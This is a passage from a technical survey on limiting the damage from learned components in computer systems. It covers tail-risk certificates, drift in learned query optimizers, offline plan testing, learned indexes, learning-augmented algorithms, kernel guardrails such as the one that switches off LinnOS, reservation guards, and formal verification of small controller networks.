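The heuristics optimised for the average did worse than first-come-first-served on 7.5 per cent of request streams, mostly short ones. They had learned to reject low-value requests and wait for better ones. On a long stream, enough good requests arrive later to fill the batch, but a short stream may end before the batch is full. The heuristics can't distinguish short streams from long ones. On average, gains on the long streams outweighed losses on the short ones.

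Training on harder streams did not help, because gains elsewhere could still offset each loss in the search. With CVaR as the objective, the language model wrote heuristics that limit how many requests they reject early and take the remaining room into account. The human design in the table limits rejections similarly, though it gained only half as much on average.

In this example, protecting the tail reduced the average gain from 29.8 to 12.3 per cent, so an operator who cares only about total throughput might reasonably prefer the riskier heuristic. But in two other case studies, packing virtual machines onto hosts and placing servers near clients, the CVaR heuristics also had better averages than those optimised for the average. This surprising result may be due more to how unevenly these searches perform than to CVaR.

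### What the 99 per cent certificate covers

TAILOR can also certify a finished heuristic. The reasoning connects CVaR to regret. A new heuristic's regret on any workload equals the baseline's regret plus the difference between their costs. The tail average of a sum is never greater than the sum of the tail averages, so:

CVaR(new regret) ≤ CVaR(baseline regret) + CVaR(difference)

If the last term is negative, the new heuristic has lower regret in the tail, and showing this doesn't require computing the best possible result. To allow for luck in the choice of test cases, Karimi and colleagues run both heuristics on about 28,000 fresh workloads and calculate a pessimistic upper limit for the CVaR. They issue a certificate, with 99 per cent confidence, only if that limit is below zero. Across seven kinds of problem, 24 of 35 runs received certificates. These included all five runs of the Azure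 request example, but none of the runs on a problem that involved packing items as they arrive.

The certificate covers the average of the worst 5 per cent, so performance on individual workloads can still get worse. It compares the heuristic only with the baseline, which may be poor. It also requires a limit on how much worse than the baseline the heuristic could be, which the team currently works out by hand. It does not cover running time, and many of the generated heuristics for placing servers exceeded their time allowance on new workloads.

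An auditor should also ask what counts as one case. In the Azure example, each case is a stream, not a request or a customer. The heuristic can improve every stream by turning away short requests, and the people who sent those requests would not appear in the tail.

The most important limit is that a certificate holds only for the mix of workloads used in testing. If the mix changes, the operator has to test again.

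### How databases drift

Engineers call it *distribution shift* when the conditions in use differ from those in training. Databases are a good place to study it because their contents and queries change all the time.

The query planner, which database engineers usually call a query optimizer, compares plans that combine tables in different orders or use different methods for a step. Its cost estimates depend on the predicted number of rows each step will produce, and those predictions can be very wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of the films in a database come from Germany and 5 per cent are in German. An optimizer that treats these facts as unrelated multiplies the two percentages and estimates that 0.25 per cent of films match both, but the true figure may be close to 5 per cent. The optimizer may then choose a method that works well for a few rows but very badly for thousands.

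Learned query optimizers use the running times of past queries to choose better plans. Bao steers the ordinary optimizer of the PostgreSQL database by switching off some of its methods. Lero also works through that optimizer and uses a model to compare candidate plans in pairs. Balsa builds the whole plan itself.

To measure how well they cope with change, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeurBench*, define a drift factor, d, between 0 and 1. They treat the old and new data as two probability distributions, P and P′, and M as the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The drift factor is then:

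d = [½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(P′, M)] ÷ log 2

The drift measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Real databases contain only the changes that happened to occur, so the team trained a generative model on yearly copies of a film database and used it to produce data with a chosen amount of drift. To check the model, they generated a copy for 2017 from earlier years. The learned optimizers slowed down on it much as they did on the real 2017 data.

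All three optimizers got slower as drift increased. A score for how often Lero ranked the best plan among its top three fell from 0.65 on the original data to 0.48 at d = 0.1, which the team calls mild, and to 0.39 at d = 0.5, so most of the decline had occurred by d = 0.1. Balsa was the most erratic because it depends entirely on its model, but it beat PostgreSQL by wider margins on some queries. These comparisons count the time taken to run a plan but not the time taken to choose it, which probably favors the learned optimizers.

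The same thing happened with indexes, which find where a record is stored. A learned index predicts the position and then searches nearby. At d = 0.5, the average search range of the learned index XIndex had grown from 4.6 to 12.8. The range for the B+-tree, the standard hand-designed index, had grown only from 3.5 to 3.7, because a B+-tree doesn't rely on any pattern in the data.

Regular retraining restored the optimizers' advantage over PostgreSQL when the data changed gradually. Zhao and colleagues also built a router that sends each query to the optimizer it predicts will be fastest. At d = 0.5, the router beat PostgreSQL by 15 per cent even though the optimizers were not retrained. However, the router's training data included measurements at that level of drift. On data with unfamiliar drift, the gain was up to 12 per cent.

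### Counting queries one by one

Most studies of learned optimizers report the total time for a set of queries. *RELOAD* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared times for each query separately and found that Balsa's plans were slower than PostgreSQL's on 57.7 per cent of 26 test queries. The test was demanding because none of the 26 shared a template with the training queries.

The team counts two kinds of failure during training. In a plateau, the learned optimizer never catches up with the ordinary one on a given query. In a rebound, it gets ahead and later falls behind again. A query counts as slower only if the difference exceeds normal variation between runs. Balsa had four plateaus and 12 rebounds on the 26 queries, and Bao failed on 22 of them. An operator who stopped training when the total looked good could easily have done so while some queries were getting slower again.

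RELOAD, an addition to such optimizers, makes them revisit recent and badly predicted examples more often and gives them a better starting point. It cut Balsa's failures from 16 to nine. On the same test, Balsa with RELOAD was 1.55 times as fast as PostgreSQL overall, but it still failed on about a third of the queries. On a second benchmark, TPC-DS, it ran at 0.98 times PostgreSQL's speed, slightly slower than using no learning.

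### Why companies hesitate

Tian gives regressions like these as one reason for the database industry's caution, along with the cost of training and running models. Production systems are also far more complicated than research prototypes, and engineers have to be able to explain and debug their behavior. When Microsoft first tried to steer the optimizer of SCOPE, its internal data system, it chose random combinations of the optimizer's 256 rules. Zhang and colleagues found debugging "almost impossible" when a job unexpectedly slowed down. QO-Advisor therefore changes only one rule at a time, so that engineers can easily understand and reverse each change.

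### Testing plans before use

QO-Advisor also tests its suggestions before customers' jobs depend on them. It recompiles each job with the proposed change and drops the change if the estimated cost goes up. It then runs a sample of the remaining jobs outside production, one for each recurring template. A change passes the final check only if its predicted reduction in total processing time is at least 10 per cent. QO-Advisor then applies the approved change whenever that job recurs.

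A single trial was unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated jobs a week later, more than 40 per cent of them regressed. The changes may not have been the cause, because when the team ran a set of jobs ten times each without changes, the running time of over 90 per cent of them varied by more than 5 per cent. The final check therefore predicts the saving from how much data a job reads and writes, which is steadier than its running time.

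AutoSteer, another production system, tests a fixed number of promising plans for each query. Yi, Tian and colleagues argue in *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) that both systems use their testing time inefficiently. Their alternative, LimeQO, keeps a table of running times with a row for each query and a column for each of 49 optimizer settings. Most cells start out empty. Queries that run fast under one setting tend to perform similarly under others, so LimeQO can estimate the empty cells and test the most promising ones. It stops a trial once the plan has taken longer than the best one known for that query. On a set of 3,133 queries, an hour and a half of testing cut the total running time from 2.94 to 1.45 hours. Testing every cell would have taken 12 days.

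Yi and colleagues describe a "no-regressions" guarantee for such a system, because it uses only plans that have already run faster, but they note that the guarantee doesn't hold if the data changes. In a dataset of Stack Exchange questions and answers, the best setting had changed for 1 per cent of queries after a month, 10 per cent after a year and 21 per cent after two years. Settings chosen on the 2017 data still cut the total time on the 2019 data from 1.46 to 1.26 hours, but we can't tell from the total how many queries had become slower than under the default.

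The guarantee also assumes that a plan takes about as long in use as it did in testing. Microsoft's repeated runs suggest that this is often untrue on a large shared system. Offline testing is still probably the best of these defences, because it catches the worst plans before anyone depends on them. It works only for queries that recur, but more than 60 per cent of SCOPE jobs recur. LimeQO uses the ordinary optimizer's plan the first time it runs a query.

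### Hand-written heuristics fail too

A defender of learned components can fairly reply that hand-written heuristics also have terrible cases, and that engineers have rarely looked for them as hard. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for finding such cases, MetaOpt, which searches for the inputs on which a heuristic falls furthest behind the best possible result or behind another heuristic.

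One of the heuristics they studied, demand pinning, routes traffic on Microsoft's wide area network. It sends every small demand along its shortest path, then finds the best routes for the large ones. In one example, a small demand of 50 units has to get from site 1 to site 3, and the shortest path runs through site 2. There are also two large demands of 100 units each, one from site 1 to site 2 and the other from site 2 to site 3. The links they need can carry 100 units each. The small demand takes up half of each link, which leaves room for only 50 units of each large demand, so the network delivers 150 units in total. If the small demand took the longer route through sites 4 and 5, the network could deliver all 250. The heuristic therefore serves 40 per cent less demand than the optimum.

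Karimi and colleagues cite this figure as a failure of a production heuristic. The heuristic is in production, but the figure comes from a five-site network that the researchers made up, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's customers ever lost 40 per cent of their traffic. On a large network layout, MetaOpt found a gap equal to 33.9 per cent of total capacity. Restricting the search to realistic traffic, in which few pairs of sites communicate, reduced the gap by less than one percentage point.

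PostgreSQL's optimizer also has large regret. The 3,133 queries in LimeQO's test took 2.94 hours with PostgreSQL's usual plans, and would have taken 1.02 hours if each query had run with the best of the 49 settings for it.

The reply is right that a list of bad cases for learned components proves little without a similar list for the baseline. REGUARD searches for conditions in which Sage loses to BBR or the older controllers, but not for conditions in which BBR loses badly to Sage. The results therefore show that Sage had a serious and avoidable fault, but not that BBR is safer overall.

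Hand-written rules seem easier to repair. After studying the bad cases, Namyar and colleagues changed demand pinning so that it pins a small demand only if its shortest path also has few links. This condition reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5. Fine-tuning Sage worsened its normal behaviour, and the repair that worked was to place a set of readable rules around it.

People have also had years to adapt to the faults of an old heuristic. On a typical day, up to 9 per cent of SCOPE jobs carry hints that override the optimizer's default settings, many of which users found by trial and error. A replacement with fewer bad cases may still have new ones, which nobody has worked around yet.

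## Limiting the damage without trusting the model

Searches and trial runs find a model's faults only in the conditions somebody thought to try. Engineers can instead assume that the model will sometimes be badly wrong, and build the system to limit the damage. One way is to design the component so that the damage stays within a limit whatever the model predicts. Another is to monitor the system while the model runs, and overrule the model or switch it off when a measurement looks bad.

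### Finding a record with an unreliable model

Suppose a table holds 100 million web-server log entries, sorted by time, and a program needs the entry from one exact moment. Databases usually find it with a B-tree, which uses the requested key (here, the time) to find a small stretch of the table that must contain the entry if it exists. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of model, because it turns a key into an approximate position. If the tree stores only every hundredth key, its answer can be up to 99 positions off, by the reasoning in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020). Kraska and colleagues replaced the tree with a trained model that predicts the position.

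The model's predictions are rarely exact, so the index also stores how wrong they can be. Building the index takes three steps:

1. Train a model to predict each key's position in the sorted table.
2. Run the model on every stored key and compare the prediction with the true position.
3. Store the largest over-prediction and the largest under-prediction.

For each lookup, the database runs the model to predict the record's position, then searches only the range allowed by the model's worst errors in each direction. Suppose the model predicts position 5,000, and its worst errors are 40 positions too high and 60 too low. The record must then be between positions 4,960 and 5,060. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds it in about seven steps. With a useless model, the range could be the whole table, and the search would take 27 steps. The database finds the right record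 in both cases, so a bad model only makes the lookup slower.

The published design limits the lost time too. A model at the top picks one of thousands of small models, each with its own stored errors. If a small model's error exceeds a threshold, such as 128 positions, the program that builds the index replaces that model with an ordinary B-tree before any query depends on the model. On data that no model fits, the whole index becomes a B-tree.

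The stored errors cover only keys that were in the table when the program measured them, but a query might ask for every entry after noon when no entry has exactly that time. If the model's predictions sometimes fall as the keys rise, it can point to the wrong range for a missing key, and the query would return the wrong entries. Kraska and colleagues suggest using models whose predictions never fall, or widening the range whenever a search ends at its edge. Insertions also cause trouble, because a new entry near the start moves every later one along by one position. *ALEX* (2019) reports that the original design didn't allow inserts, updates or deletions, and presents an index that does.

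*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) describes a different search method, which needs no stored errors. The search starts at the predicted position and tries entries at doubling distances until it has passed the key, then finishes with a binary search. If the prediction is off by ε positions, this takes at most about 2 log₂ ε steps. That is 20 steps for an error of 1,000 positions and 51 for an error of 50 million, and 51 is roughly twice as many as an ordinary binary search of the whole table would take. The operator therefore risks roughly doubling the number of steps in exchange for much faster lookups when the model is good.

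In the 2017 tests, learned indexes were mostly 1.5 to 3 times as fast as B-trees on numbers, but five of the seven versions tried on text were slower. *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (Croquevielle, Sokolovskii and Heinis, 2026) proves a more general limit. For most known designs, the worst-case lookup time grows at least in proportion to log(n/K), where n is the number of records and K is the number of models in the final stage. A B-tree's time grows with log n. With 100 million records and 10,000 models, log(n/K) is half of log n, which is a useful improvement but only a constant factor. To improve the worst case by more than a constant factor, an index would need almost as many models as records. Anyone who can choose which records go into the table may also be able to widen the search ranges, though the answers would stay correct.

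### Consistency and robustness

A database can check a predicted position immediately by looking at the record there. Schedulers and caches can't check their choices this way, because how good a choice was depends on requests that have not yet arrived. A branch of theory called *algorithms with predictions* offers a different kind of guarantee for these decisions.

The theory measures an algorithm by its competitive ratio. This is the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future, in the worst case. Regret compares the same two quantities by subtracting them. When an algorithm uses a prediction, the ratio depends on the prediction's error, η, so Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, write it as c(η) and define two properties:

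- **Consistency** is c(0), the ratio when the prediction is exactly right.
- **Robustness** is the largest value that c(η) can take, however wrong the prediction is.

An algorithm with good consistency benefits from a good model, and robustness limits the damage from a bad one. The proof of robustness needs no assumptions about how the model works or what errors it makes.

### When to shut down an idle server

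Suppose a server is idle. Keeping it on costs 1 unit a minute, and shutting it down and restarting it later costs 100 units. The next job is x minutes away, but nobody knows x. The lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and 100. Theorists call this a rent-or-buy problem, or "ski rental", after a skier who can rent skis each day or buy a pair.

Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to keep the server on for 100 minutes and then shut it down. In the worst case, the next job arrives just after the shutdown. The operator has then used 200 units when 100 would have been enough, so the competitive ratio is 2.

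A model that predicts the gap could help, but following it blindly removes the limit. If it predicts a gap of 60 minutes, an operator who trusts it will leave the server on. If the next job then arrives after 10,000 minutes, the operator has spent 10,000 units instead of 100.

Kumar and colleagues restore the limit with a number λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust in the model. Writing b for the cost of a shutdown, their rule is:

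- If the predicted gap is b or longer, shut down after λb minutes.
- If the predicted gap is shorter than b, shut down after b/λ minutes.

When the model predicts a long gap, the server stays on for λb minutes and then shuts down, which incurs the cost b. If the prediction is right, the lowest possible cost is b, so the ratio is (λb + b) ÷ b = 1 + λ. The prediction does the most harm when a job arrives just after the shutdown. Staying on would then have cost only λb, so the ratio is (λb + b) ÷ λb = 1 + 1/λ.

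When the model correctly predicts a short gap, the job arrives before any shutdown and the total is the lowest possible. If the model predicts a short gap but the gap lasts longer than b/λ minutes, the total is b/λ + b when b would have been enough, so the ratio is also 1 + 1/λ. The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ.

With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the server shuts down after 50 minutes if the model predicts a long gap and after 200 if it predicts a short one. (The published rule counts in whole days, which can make its costs one unit lower.)

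| Predicted gap | Actual gap | Lowest possible cost | Rule with λ = 0.5 | Following the model blindly | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| 300 | just over 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 200 |

The rule never costs more than three times the minimum, whatever the model predicts. This bound is worse than the factor of 2 the operator could guarantee without a model. With λ = 0.1, the two ratios are 1.1 and 11. With λ = 1, both are 2 and the prediction has no effect.

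Wei and Zhang (2020) show in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the model predicts a very long gap. To stay within 1 + λ times the minimum when the prediction is right, the rule has to shut the server down within about λb minutes. A job can always arrive just afterwards, and the ratio to the minimum is then about 1 + 1/λ or worse.

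Choosing the shutdown time at random improves both figures. For this server with λ = 0.5, the expected ratios are at most about 1.27 and 2.61. The 2018 conference version of Kumar and colleagues' paper gave a robustness figure that was slightly too low, and the current version corrects it. An auditor who relies on a theorem should check which version the operator used.

Trusting predictions can do far more damage in scheduling. Suppose a processor has 100 jobs of unknown length and must minimize the sum of their finishing times. If the jobs take turns, the total is always less than twice the minimum. Wei and Zhang prove that any scheduling method that achieves the minimum whenever the predicted job lengths are correct can produce a total 100 times the minimum when they are wrong.

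*Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* (2021) extends the rent-or-buy rule to devices with several sleep states. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) tests similar rules on recorded idle periods, using the power states of a mobile hard drive. The predictions were the true idle times with random noise added, so the test shows how the rules respond to good and bad predictions, but not how good a real model's predictions would be.

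### The same idea in a cache

The ideal cache policy evicts the item whose next request is furthest away, so a learned policy would naturally predict when each item will next be requested. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show that following these predictions blindly can perform very badly even if the average error is small. For example, suppose a cache has room for two items and the model wrongly predicts that item A will be requested very soon. The cache keeps A while requests alternate between B and C, which evict each other, so one bad prediction makes every request miss.

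Their algorithm, Predictive Marker, builds on a classical one named Marker. Marker marks each item when it is requested, and evicts only unmarked items. If every item is marked and the cache needs room, Marker clears all the marks. Predictive Marker uses the predictions only to choose which unmarked item to evict. In the example, A loses its mark when C first arrives. C takes B's place, and when B returns, A is the only unmarked item, so the algorithm evicts A. From then on, B and C both stay in the cache.

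Lykouris and Vassilvitskii prove that the competitive ratio is

2 + O(min(√(η/OPT), log k))

Here k is the number of items the cache can hold, OPT is the number of misses under the ideal policy, η is the total error in the predicted times, and O omits a constant factor. With perfect predictions, the ratio is 2. It rises as the predictions get worse, but the log k term caps it at roughly the ratio that the best randomised policies achieve without predictions.

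*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improves on this with a method named GUARD. GUARD matches the ideal policy when predictions are perfect, and its robustness is 2Hₖ + 2, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. It adds only a small, fixed amount of work to each request.

For a cache of 1,000 items, 2Hₖ + 2 is about 17. A guarantee of at most 17 times the ideal number of misses would reassure few operators. In the database example from Huang and colleagues' study of metastable failures, doubling the misses was enough to overload the database. But ordinary heuristics have a much worse limit. Any policy that makes no random choices, including the standard one of evicting the least recently used item, can incur about k times the ideal number of misses, or 1,000 times in this case. Such policies work well anyway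 because real traffic seldom resembles the worst case. These limits rule out unbounded failures, but they are poor guides to how much capacity an operator needs.

### What the proofs leave out

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that the theorems' guarantees usually omit the resources needed to compute predictions and retrain the model, as well as effects on other components. A proof about cache misses, for instance, would not include the processor time that the model uses. They also warn that replacing the predictor with a language model brings no guarantee without a new proof.

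Proving a bound also requires a problem simple enough to analyse. The rent-or-buy proof involves one unknown number and two fixed costs. If the cost of a shutdown depended on what other servers were doing, the proof would no longer apply. A Linux scheduler affects memory, disks and other programs' deadlines at once, and a mathematical model of these effects is hard to build and only approximates the running system. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to monitor the running system.

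### Guardrails for an operating system

Saxena and colleagues propose that kernel developers write guardrails as short declarations. A compiler would turn each one into a monitor that runs inside the kernel, either as a BPF program or as a kernel module. REGUARD's rules correct a controller's individual decisions, whereas these guardrails can also replace a whole policy. The team lists six properties for them to check:

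| Property | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those in training |
| Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | A congestion controller doesn't overreact to noisy measurements |
| Decisions are legal | A model doesn't hand out more memory than the machine has |
| Decisions are good enough | A cache policy gets more hits than random eviction would |
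| The model is worth its cost | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| The system stays fair and keeps working | No task waits too long for the processor |

Random eviction is a low standard for a cache policy. A stricter check is harder, because running one policy doesn't show how many hits another would have had.

When a check fails, the guardrail takes one or more of four actions: logging the failure, replacing the learned policy with a fallback, starting to retrain the model on newer data, and lowering the priority of some tasks or killing them. The last is drastic, and the team recommends it only where a fallback isn't feasible. Retraining happens offline, so it can't stop a failure in progress, and the system needs protection from programs that trigger retraining on purpose.

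A guardrail consists of a property and at least one action, and a property consists of triggers and rules. A trigger sets when the rules are checked, either at regular intervals or whenever the kernel calls a certain function. A rule is an expression that should be true, such as "latency is at most 20 milliseconds". The monitors share a small store of measurements, so one rule can combine data from different parts of the kernel.

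### Switching off LinnOS

The team's worked example is LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a flash drive will handle a request quickly or slowly. If the model predicts a slow response, the system withdraws the request and sends it to another drive that holds a copy of the data. When the model predicts a fast response and the drive turns out to be slow, the team calls it a false submit. The guardrail has three parts:

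- **Trigger:** a timer that fires every second.
- **Rule:** the false-submit rate is at most 0.05.
- **Action:** set the switch that enables the model to "off".

In the test, LinnOS made enough bad predictions to break the rule. The guardrail then returned the system to its default behaviour, and the average response time fell below that of a copy of LinnOS without the guardrail. This was a single test on one model, and the team calls its experiments preliminary.

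The example also shows how much a monitor depends on the component it monitors. According to slides for the same work by Saxena and colleagues, LinnOS's own code has to calculate the false-submit rate, save it to the shared store, and check the switch before using a prediction. A bug in the calculation would silently disable the guardrail. The published rule also has no condition for turning the model back on.

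The rule covers only one of the model's two possible mistakes. If LinnOS wrongly predicts a slow response, it sends the request elsewhere and cannot measure how fast the first drive would have been. A model that rejected every drive would therefore have a false-submit rate of zero.

### SOL and Orca

SOL, Microsoft's 2022 framework for learned agents on cloud servers, also pairs checks with corrective actions. Developers supply functions that validate the agent's inputs, assess its outputs, measure its performance and respond to problems. Saxena and colleagues, who are proposing an alternative, object that these functions take a lot of work to write and that each set covers only one agent. Several learned components can together make a machine unfair or slow even if each passes its own checks. The alternative from Saxena's team allows rules about the whole system, but they haven't yet shown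 such a rule working across several models.

Orca, a congestion controller from 2020, continuously runs a classical algorithm called Cubic. Cubic controls sending from moment to moment, and a learned model adjusts it at longer intervals. Orca therefore keeps much of Cubic's predictable behaviour, uses little computing power, and needs no sudden switch to a fallback. Saxena and colleagues object that the design is specific to congestion control. Running Cubic also doesn't give Orca a proven bound on its behaviour, because the model's adjustments still affect what the connection sends.

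### A guard that acts before the harm

A newer design takes certain decisions away from the model. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, considers servers that run a language model for several customers. Some customers have an assured service, with a deadline for each request up to an agreed number of requests, and the others use whatever capacity remains. A learned component predicts how long requests will take and decides which to admit. If it underestimates these times, it admits too many requests, and assured requests finish late.

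Tsai's guard identifies each customer's class from an authenticated identity before the learned component handles the request. It reserves a fixed number of places in every one-second window for assured requests and starts those requests before all others. The learned component controls only the remaining places.

Tsai tested this on two graphics processors with a predictor deliberately miscalibrated in four ways, running each ten times. None of the 2,880 assured requests missed its deadline with the guard, compared with 86 to 94 per cent without it. Both parts of the guard mattered, because in a separate run that admitted the same requests but did not start assured ones first, 71 per cent were late.

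The guard also comes with a bound. If a request takes at most s to run, the server can run C requests at once, and B places are reserved in each window, an assured request finishes within

s × (1 + ⌈B/C⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The request may first have to wait up to s for a running job to finish. After that, the assured requests run in groups of C. With s = 660 milliseconds and B = C = 4, the limit is 1,320 milliseconds. The 40 successful runs reserved six places, however, which gives a limit of 1,980 milliseconds, longer than the deadline of 1,820. Their success is evidence from experiment and doesn't follow from the bound. The bound itself uses a measured value for s and assumes that unfinished assured requests don't pile up from one window to the next.

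The protection failed once Tsai went beyond those conditions:

- When the guard reserved more places than the server had capacity for, 69 per cent of assured requests were late.
- When the deadline was shorter than the time a request takes to run, up to 49 per cent were late.
- When 38 per cent of assured requests were too long to meet the deadline at all, 62 per cent of assured requests were late. The guard counts requests and ignores their size, so it admitted the long ones, and they held up many of the shorter ones.

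On recorded traffic with sudden bursts, the guard rejected a third of assured requests for exceeding the reservation, but every one it admitted was on time. Without the guard, about nine in ten assured requests were late. The guard can't protect against a learned component that reduces the server's capacity, for example by placing work badly.

A fixed limit on each class of customer, a very old technique, protected assured requests equally well when requests were of similar size. Tsai acknowledges that the mechanism is classical. The protection comes from the reservation, which would work the same way around a bad hand-written rule.

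A guard of this type can ensure that the first four assured requests in each second get a place, but it can't enforce a promise such as 95 per cent of requests finishing within two seconds, because no single late request breaks that promise. Tsai treats such targets as statistical, to be estimated from measurements. The CVaR certificates from TAILOR are also statistical.

Using a guard also means trusting the information it relies on. Tsai tested separate gateway software that ranks requests by a priority label. When Tsai swapped the labels of two classes, the same five requests went from all on time to all late. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system that uses a model to decide who gets access to what. A fixed program runs after the model and blocks any grant that a hand-written rule forbids, so even a compromised model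 can't override the rules. But verifying that program won't reveal mistakes in the rules themselves, and a mistaken rule locks out people who should have access.

### Where monitoring falls short

A monitor that checks results can react only after some of them are bad. If a drive handles 50,000 requests a second, LinnOS could make tens of thousands of bad predictions before the next check. A steady 2,500 false submits a second, or 5 per cent of all requests, would never break the rule. That may be acceptable for slow reads, which end when the data arrives, but it is more serious when the damage outlasts its cause. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, repeated requests kept the queue full long after the surge had passed, so switching off a model that had caused such a surge would not empty the queue.

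The fallback may be no better than the model. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a 50-millisecond limit on page faults, the delays that occur when a program needs data that isn't in memory, but they also report that page faults under Linux's existing heuristics can take hundreds of milliseconds. A guardrail with that limit could replace a learned memory manager with a policy that breaks the same limit. A fallback can also lack something the rest of the system has come to depend on, such as the complete audit records that Venus keeps.

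Guardrails can also conflict. Saxena and colleagues warn that fixing one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between them. For example, one guardrail might lower the priority of background tasks whenever page faults become slow, and another might raise it again when any of those tasks has waited more than 100 milliseconds. The machine could switch between the two states indefinitely, even with both guardrails working as designed. Saxena and colleagues leave this problem open, and it gets harder as operators add more learned components, each with its own guardrails.

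## Proving properties of a trained network

Fallbacks and reserved capacity limit the damage from a bad model, but engineers can also try to prove that the model itself has certain properties. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program or network meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. Testing can't establish this, because even a single input variable has far more possible values than anyone could try.

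### Passing a range through a network

The simplest method, interval propagation, feeds a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a toy congestion controller has one input, x, which is the current queueing delay as a fraction of the highest delay seen. Its output, y, raises the sending rate if positive and lowers it if negative. Between them are two units, each of which computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

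- h₁ = max(0, 4x − 2)
- h₂ = max(0, 2x)
- y = h₂ − 2h₁

An engineer wants to prove that this controller never raises its rate when x is between 0.75 and 1. The proof takes three steps:

1. Over that range, h₁ is between 1 and 2.
2. Over the same range, h₂ is between 1.5 and 2.
3. The lowest y could be is the smallest h₂ minus twice the largest h₁, which is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The highest is the largest h₂ minus twice the smallest h₁, which is 2 − 2 = 0.

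The output therefore always lies between −2.5 and 0, and the controller never raises its rate in these conditions.

The true range is narrower, from −2 to −0.5. The proved range is too wide because its upper end combines the largest h₂, which occurs when x is 1, with the smallest h₁, which occurs when x is 0.75. The delay can't have both values at once, but the method treats the two units as independent. A real network has many more units and layers, and each layer can loosen the proved range further, until it is too wide to be useful.

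If the engineer starts from 0.7 instead of 0.75, the proved range becomes −2.6 to 0.4 and the proof fails, although the true outputs are still all negative. Splitting the inputs into three pieces, each 0.1 wide, gives proved upper limits of 0, −0.6 and −1.2, which proves the property. Splitting cannot prove a false property, so the proof would always fail if the inputs included x = 0.65, where the output is 0.1 and the controller raises its rate.

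A failed interval proof doesn't show whether the property is false or the range is too loose. Exact solvers, such as the open-source program Marabou, settle this by searching for an input that breaks the property, and they either find one or prove that none exists. But in the worst case, their running time doubles with every unit added to the network.

### What a property looks like

A property has the form "for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(N(x)) is true", where N is the network, P describes a situation and Q describes an acceptable output. One example is the rule that a sender must not raise its rate while delay is growing. For a controller whose inputs include the last ten changes in delay, P could be "all ten changes are above zero" and Q could be "the output is zero or less".

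Safety properties like this one require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, such as a sender on an empty link speeding up. Robustness properties require that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

Someone has to turn each vague word in a property into a number. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) defines "close-to-minimum latency" as at most 1.01 times the lowest latency seen so far. The team concedes that its choice of such constants is "fairly ad hoc".

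### What whiRL found

That paper introduced whiRL, an early demonstration that formal verification could work on learned controllers for computer systems. These networks are small because engineers have already condensed their inputs into a few meaningful measurements. The paper lists 48 units for Aurora, a congestion controller, 384 for Pensieve, a video controller, and 20 for DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a cluster's processors and memory.

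Some of the properties involve several decisions in a row, so whiRL joins k copies of the network into one larger network. The inputs to each copy must be consistent with the previous copy's decision, and Marabou then searches the whole chain for a violation. This is called bounded model checking because it covers only runs of up to k steps.

| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On an excellent link, it doesn't keep the same rate forever | No violation up to 10 steps |
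| Aurora | On an excellent link, it eventually speeds up | Violated |
| Aurora | When at least half of its packets go missing, it slows down at once | Violated |
| Aurora | When such losses continue, it eventually slows down | No violation reported up to 8 steps, but later shown to be false |
| Pensieve | When downloads are fast, it eventually leaves the lowest picture quality | Violated at every length tried, from 2 to 8 steps |
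| Pensieve | When downloads are slow and little video is left in the buffer, it doesn't keep choosing higher quality | No violation up to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | Four rules on when to start jobs and when to wait | Three violated, one proved |

In one violation, Aurora had a link with almost no delay and no losses, yet it kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Pensieve could play all but the first four seconds of a 36-second video at the lowest quality while its inputs showed that the connection could carry more. (The paper is inconsistent about which DeepRM rule it proved. It gives the number of a rule about small jobs but describes one about a large job.)

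These results apply to modified versions of the three systems. Marabou couldn't handle Aurora's activation function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it and retrained the network. Pensieve and DeepRM normally choose actions at random, weighted by probability, so the team built versions that always make the same choice for a given input. They advise readers to take the violations "with a grain of salt", partly because some of the original systems have hand-written checks that override bad decisions.

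Results that show no violation need similar caution. REGUARD, which searches for bad scenarios without a stated property, later found cases where Pensieve requested high-quality video over links that could not carry it. This looks much like the behaviour whiRL had failed to find. Both results can be correct, since whiRL examined a retrained variant for at most eight steps from the start of a video.

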